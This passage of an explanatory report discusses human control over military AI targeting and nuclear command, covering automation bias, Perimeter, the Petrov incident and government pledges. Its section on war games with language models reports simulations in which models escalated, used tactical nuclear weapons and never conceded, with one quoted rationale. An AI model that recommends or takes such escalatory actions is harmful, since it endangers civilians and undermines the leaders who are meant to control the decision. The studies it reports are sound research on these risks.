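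Congress has struggled to find out how much human approval there is. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* described this lack of knowledge in the first days of the war. On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but can't write laws, heard five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covered accountability, gaps in governance and the loss of meaningful human control. Oliverio reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The hearing was about military AI in general, so the witnesses' expert opinions don't settle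 what happened at Minab.

### Remedies

A forced delay is the simplest remedy, though it gives up some of the speed that ARI counts among the military advantages of AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested delay and two related designs on 199 people who were asked to make meals healthier with an AI's help. Some participants had to wait before seeing the advice, some had to choose first and could then revise, and some saw advice only if they asked. Together these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it, and people disliked the designs that worked best. A 30-second wait would also use a third of a 90-second time limit. Asking officers to record their own view first is probably a better use of the time, because it gives them something to compare with the machine's answer.

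The evidence for showing alternatives and uncertainty is mixed. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulation in which an agent proposed a first and second choice of plan for a group of uncrewed vehicles. Its first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions. Operators chose better when the display also showed the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, and they took no longer. But *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reports that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The results may differ because of what the display gives people to check. An officer can compare "the lorry is 80% likely to be a launcher, but no image is newer than Tuesday" with other facts, while a fluent paragraph arguing for the label mostly just makes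 it more persuasive.

A second reviewer is a stronger safeguard when the two reviewers make their errors independently. If each independently misses 30% of wrong targets, both will miss only 9%, but the figure could stay at 30% if both read the same outdated file. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events an automated aid hadn't announced and to follow its wrong instructions. The second reviewer should therefore work from different sources and not see the first one's answer. A second review also takes time. If both officers in the example reviewed all 80 nominations, each would have 45 seconds per nomination.

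Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bipartisan bill would require commanders, for five years after enactment, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Missile defence would be exempt, which is sensible given how little time its crews have. But the requirement might not have saved the school, because the outdated military record could have counted as a non-AI source and would have confirmed the target. Requiring a recent source that doesn't derive from the original record would be more useful.

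Training helps with some errors. In the same experiment on crews, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the aid left out. The doctors' 20 hours of instruction didn't protect them from bad advice. Officers probably need practice with the particular system they will use, including cases where it fails, more than a general course on AI.

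To test whether officers are checking the targets they approve, auditors could plant nominations they know to be wrong, with a block that stops these from reaching a weapon. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If officers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, a commander can estimate how much their approval adds. The plants also make errors less rare, which may keep officers more alert. Approval rates are easy to audit, since the software can log every click, but a high rate alone doesn't show whether officers are checking. Setting a quota for refusals wouldn't help, because officers could meet it by rejecting targets at random.

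How superiors use the results also matters. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer of these errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. An officer who answers only for the number of approvals has an incentive to check less carefully.

### When people are the weak point

All this assumes that involving a careful person is worthwhile, but people have made terrible mistakes without AI. Crootof compares Minab with a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and with an August 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Officials called the 2015 strike a tragic incident and the 2021 strike a tragic mistake.

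*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) is a first-hand account of a smaller error. In August 2009 Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon that was 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that enemy fighters were closing in. Ramos authorised fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants a person to make the decision to kill in ground combat. Schogol reports that Joseph Votel, a retired general, also favours AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people can.

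Whether machine support reduces harm depends partly on its accuracy. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Software has improved a great deal since then, so the comparison may be quite different now.

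The number of wrong targets hit also depends on the volume of strikes. If people choose 100 targets and get 10% wrong, they hit 10 wrong targets. If software cuts the error rate to 4% but raises the number of strikes to 500, they hit 20. Supporters can reply that some of the extra strikes might shorten a war, which is possible but very hard to measure.

Software that looks for reasons not to strike is probably the safest place to start. A program could search recent imagery, aid agencies' reports and public listings for signs of a school, and hold the target until an officer has dealt with what it found. If officers trusted its warnings too much, they would lose some legitimate targets but wouldn't kill people by mistake as a result. They could still make the other common error of treating the absence of a warning as clearance, so the display should show how old each source is and which ones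 the program skipped.

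## Nuclear command and other strategic decisions

A commander can usually delay an air strike while somebody checks a doubtful target, but a president warned of incoming nuclear missiles may have only minutes to decide how to respond. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast can take less than 15.

Nuclear command has five functions, and software already does much of the work in some of them:

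| Function | What happens | Automation now | What people have proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track the missiles | Computers have processed the signals for decades | AI that spots launches sooner or filters out false alarms |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and how large it is | Computers combine the data | AI that draws on more sources |
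| Planning | Staff prepare options for the leader | Computers match weapons to targets | Language models that draft or compare options |
| Authorisation | The leader decides | None that outsiders know of, apart from the partial case of Russia's Perimeter | Automatic retaliation |
| Execution | Crews check the order and launch | Missiles guide themselves after launch | Faster and more robust communications |

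In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would help leaders make nuclear decisions but must never make them. That position would allow AI in the first three functions.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. The system entered service in 1985. Much of the public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear communications. As Yarynich described it, Perimeter worked in steps:

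1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on, which gave permission in advance.
2. Sensors looked for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

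This is conditional delegation, like the order a ship's captain signs before a missile attack. The machine determined whether the conditions were met, but people still had to launch the rockets.

The system's existence is well established. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that it was still in service. Outsiders disagree about how much choice the bunker crew had, whether the system could ever work without them, and what Russia has changed since. Yarynich said that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

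Yarynich also thought that Perimeter made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait when a warning was uncertain. The design supports this argument, since Perimeter waited for explosions and didn't act on a radar signal. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it couldn't deter an enemy who didn't know about it.

To prepare for the same situation, each new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, who open them only if the government has been destroyed.

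### The 1983 false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow. A new system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov's stated reasons were that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radars hadn't confirmed the launches. Yury Votintsev, the general in charge of Soviet missile defence, confirmed the incident in the 1990s.

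People disagree about how close the incident came to causing a war. Petrov couldn't launch anything, and his superiors would have had the radar data too. Russian officials have since said that a single warning system could never have triggered a launch. Others reply that the Soviet leadership was unusually fearful that autumn, so it might have believed a report of an attack. Petrov kept a false report from going up the chain of command, but nobody can know what his superiors would have done with it.

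The satellite system had rated its own alert as highly reliable. An automatic assessment program would have rejected the alert only if its designers had thought to include Petrov's point about the number of missiles or had required confirmation from radar.

### What governments have promised

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

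The United States, Britain and France made the broadest written promise in 2022, in a joint paper to a nuclear treaty conference. They said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Britain's defence ministry also wrote that year that the country's nuclear weapons would remain under human political control, whatever AI its strategic systems used.

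Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 states Congress's position that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the section under the title "Sense of Congress", a form that normally expresses a view without creating an enforceable duty. The advocacy group Encode, which helped to develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

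Presidents Biden and Xi took a similar position in Lima in November 2024, as Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) noted. According to the White House's written summary, both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Trump-Xi understanding of November 2026 is known mainly from one official's account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted a week later.

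Bessent's wording also contains two different standards. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any" such decision, but also that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". (Bessent said "SI", the administration's name for AI.) The first standard would rule out the automatic mode on an Aegis ship, but the second might allow it, depending on what counts as major. Neither standard mentions nuclear weapons, so the 2024 statement is narrower but clearer.

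The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China's summary of the leaders' meeting that month called for AI to remain "always under human control" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). But the two governments want different things from these talks. In November, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

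### What "human control" leaves open

Suppose an AI system reports 40 incoming missiles with 97% confidence. A planning program then offers three options, all of them nuclear strikes, and omits the option of waiting until radar confirms the attack or the first missile lands. The president picks a strike in six minutes. Because a human made the decision, this would satisfy both the Lima statement and Section 1638's requirement for positive human action. Yet software determined what the president believed was happening and which responses came up for discussion.

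The 2022 joint paper comes closest to covering this case, because it includes actions that inform a decision. But the three governments didn't define which actions are "critical", or what a person must do to control one. An officer who watches a screen while software classifies the missiles might count as controlling that action.

A clearer pledge would deal with each function separately. For warning, a government could promise that no alert will reach a leader as a confirmed attack unless two kinds of sensor agree and an officer has examined the raw data from both. For planning, it could require every list of options to include waiting, with an estimate of which forces would survive. Automation bias is another reason for leaders to insist on these rules, since they would have very little time to question information displayed with high confidence.

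### War games with language models

Researchers have studied what language models might recommend in a nuclear crisis mainly by running simulated crises. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, a single model played eight imaginary nations, which chose among 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each. All five escalated at first, even in the scenario with no initial attack. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them.

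Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

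At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and Claude never reached it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it used nuclear weapons in one of six games and lost every match against another model. With a deadline, it used them in all eight games and won six. A buyer who tested it only in crises without a deadline would have greatly overestimated its restraint.

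### How much depends on the objective

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, so conceding usually meant losing territory. A large enough lead won the game. Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. The briefing for one scenario stated that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and another stated that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason but that all options must be considered.

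Comparing five studies suggests that these instructions matter a great deal:

| Study | What the models had to do | Size | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Pursue their nation's goals, some of which conflicted | 150 simulations | 0% to about 7% of actions, depending on the model |
| Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* | The same, but with added instructions in some runs | 10 simulations per version | None when told to think about de-escalation |
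| Payne | Gain territory, often before a deadline | 21 games | Tactical use in 20 games |
| Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* | Win, when a launch guarantees victory | 30 runs per condition | 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one option, with no game to win | About 380,000 answers | Under 2% of answers for every model |

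Touchent's test is the clearest case of an objective without a constraint. Nine models advised a country whose leadership "expects you to WIN" against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. The prompt didn't mention civilians, and the test was designed so that launching a nuclear strike was the best move. A model that held back was therefore applying a limit from its training, because the task set none.

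In the scenario where the country was already winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to reason in English, Sonnet's rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Because Sonnet's restraint varied with the language it reasoned in, it is a poor substitute for a written limit set by a commander.

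Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral, adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think privately about ways to de-escalate. The average escalation score fell by 57%, and nuclear actions fell to zero. The drop in the average score is better evidence, because the baseline had only about six nuclear actions across ten simulations. They also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their other goals, so a model that gave way to every threat would have scored well.

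The objective doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. In the same alliance scenario of Payne's game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against major cities within 16 turns. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to choose from fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts. Even without a contest, the models chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22% of their answers about escalation. Their answers also varied when the same escalation question was repeated. All five runs agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but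 only 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

None of this evidence shows how a model would perform in a real headquarters, with that headquarters' own data and instructions. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players for comparison, so their results don't show that the models are more reckless than people. But the results are a practical reason to ask a model the same question several times, under different objectives. If a program recommends a nuclear threat when told to prevail by Friday and a ceasefire when told to end the crisis safely, the leader should see both answers and both instructions.

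### Deciding to go to war

Most wars start without nuclear weapons, and AI can influence the decision to start one well before a leader considers it. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes how software might identify vehicles in an image, find patterns in troop movements and propose courses of action. Junior staff, trained analysts and senior analysts would otherwise do these jobs. The results then pass through intelligence agencies, military staffs and legal advisers to civilian leaders.

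If the intelligence service, the defence ministry and the foreign ministry all use the same model to interpret the same satellite images, their three warnings of an invasion amount to one, even though they appear independent to a leader. Each adviser should therefore state which model and sources the advice depends on.

Müller and colleagues focus on "integrators", the engineers, lawyers and project managers who fit AI into existing institutions. They contrast this work with installing encryption. Users of encryption know what they want from it, and they can tell it has failed if the enemy acts on a secret message. Leaders deciding on war often can't specify what they want from AI beyond good advice. If a leader orders a pre-emptive strike because a model classified troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can later check whether the enemy would have attacked.

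A government can still test a model on questions whose answers can be checked. It can record the model's forecasts about smaller events, such as whether a brigade will return to barracks within a month, and count how often the events it rated 70% likely happen. Poor results would be a good reason to ignore the model's forecasts of war. Success on smaller events wouldn't prove those forecasts sound, because wars are rare and an enemy may be trying to deceive the model.

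Existing rules barely address this stage. Müller and colleagues note that neither the US-led Political Declaration nor the REAIM blueprint distinguishes between using AI to decide on war and using it to fight one. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, warn that relying too much on AI in decisions could leave less room for diplomacy in a crisis. Political leaders, unlike a missile crew, can often gain time by talking to the other side.

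### For and against automation

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needed its own "dead hand" because faster and stealthier weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. Automation could also deter a surprise attack on the leadership by guaranteeing retaliation. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them.

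People make mistakes in nuclear command as well. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live American warning system and looked like a large Soviet attack. But officers also caught that error by checking satellites and radars, which showed no attack.

The value of such a check is easy to underestimate. Suppose a warning system wrongly reports a major attack on 1 day in 10,000. The chance of at least one false report in 30 years is

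$$1 - 0.9999^{10950} \approx 67\%.$$

If retaliation were automatic, that would also be the chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. If officers independently caught 99% of the false reports, the chance would fall to about 1.1%. The officers might also dismiss a real attack, but a country with submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate afterwards.

Survivable forces therefore remove much of the reason for acting quickly. The argument for automation is stronger for a country that could lose its leaders and all of its few missiles at once. Even for such a country, a system that waits for confirmed explosions, as Perimeter reportedly did, is much less dangerous than one that responds to a warning.

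Firmly excluding AI makes most sense for authorisation and the launch order, where one error could kill millions of people and nobody can recall the missiles. Excluding it altogether from warning is harder to justify, because a program that looks for signs of a false alarm might have helped Petrov. Such a program should be able to flag a possible false alarm but never to confirm an attack by itself.

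### Why rivals can't easily check

Software is much harder to inspect than missile silos, which satellites can photograph, or warheads, which inspectors counted under past treaties. If Russia showed American inspectors a program that couldn't launch anything without a human key, they would need to know that this was the program in use, that no other version existed and that nobody would replace it after they left. They would also need to read the code, which might reveal how to jam or deceive Russia's nuclear forces. If the program contained a trained model, they couldn't reliably predict how it would behave in a rare crisis, even with the full code and weights.

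A promise to keep AI out of nuclear authorisation can survive without verification, because leaders rarely want to hand over the power to start a nuclear war. A promise to limit AI in warning systems is more fragile, because a government that fears losing a few minutes may be tempted to break it, and its rival probably wouldn't notice. A government might also want enemies to believe that its retaliation is automatic, whether or not it is.

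Rivals can more easily check the conditions that make automation tempting. They can see whether missiles are on alert or whether warheads are stored separately, and they can test a crisis hotline by using it. These conditions matter because a country has less reason to hand a decision to software when it has more than ten minutes to make it.
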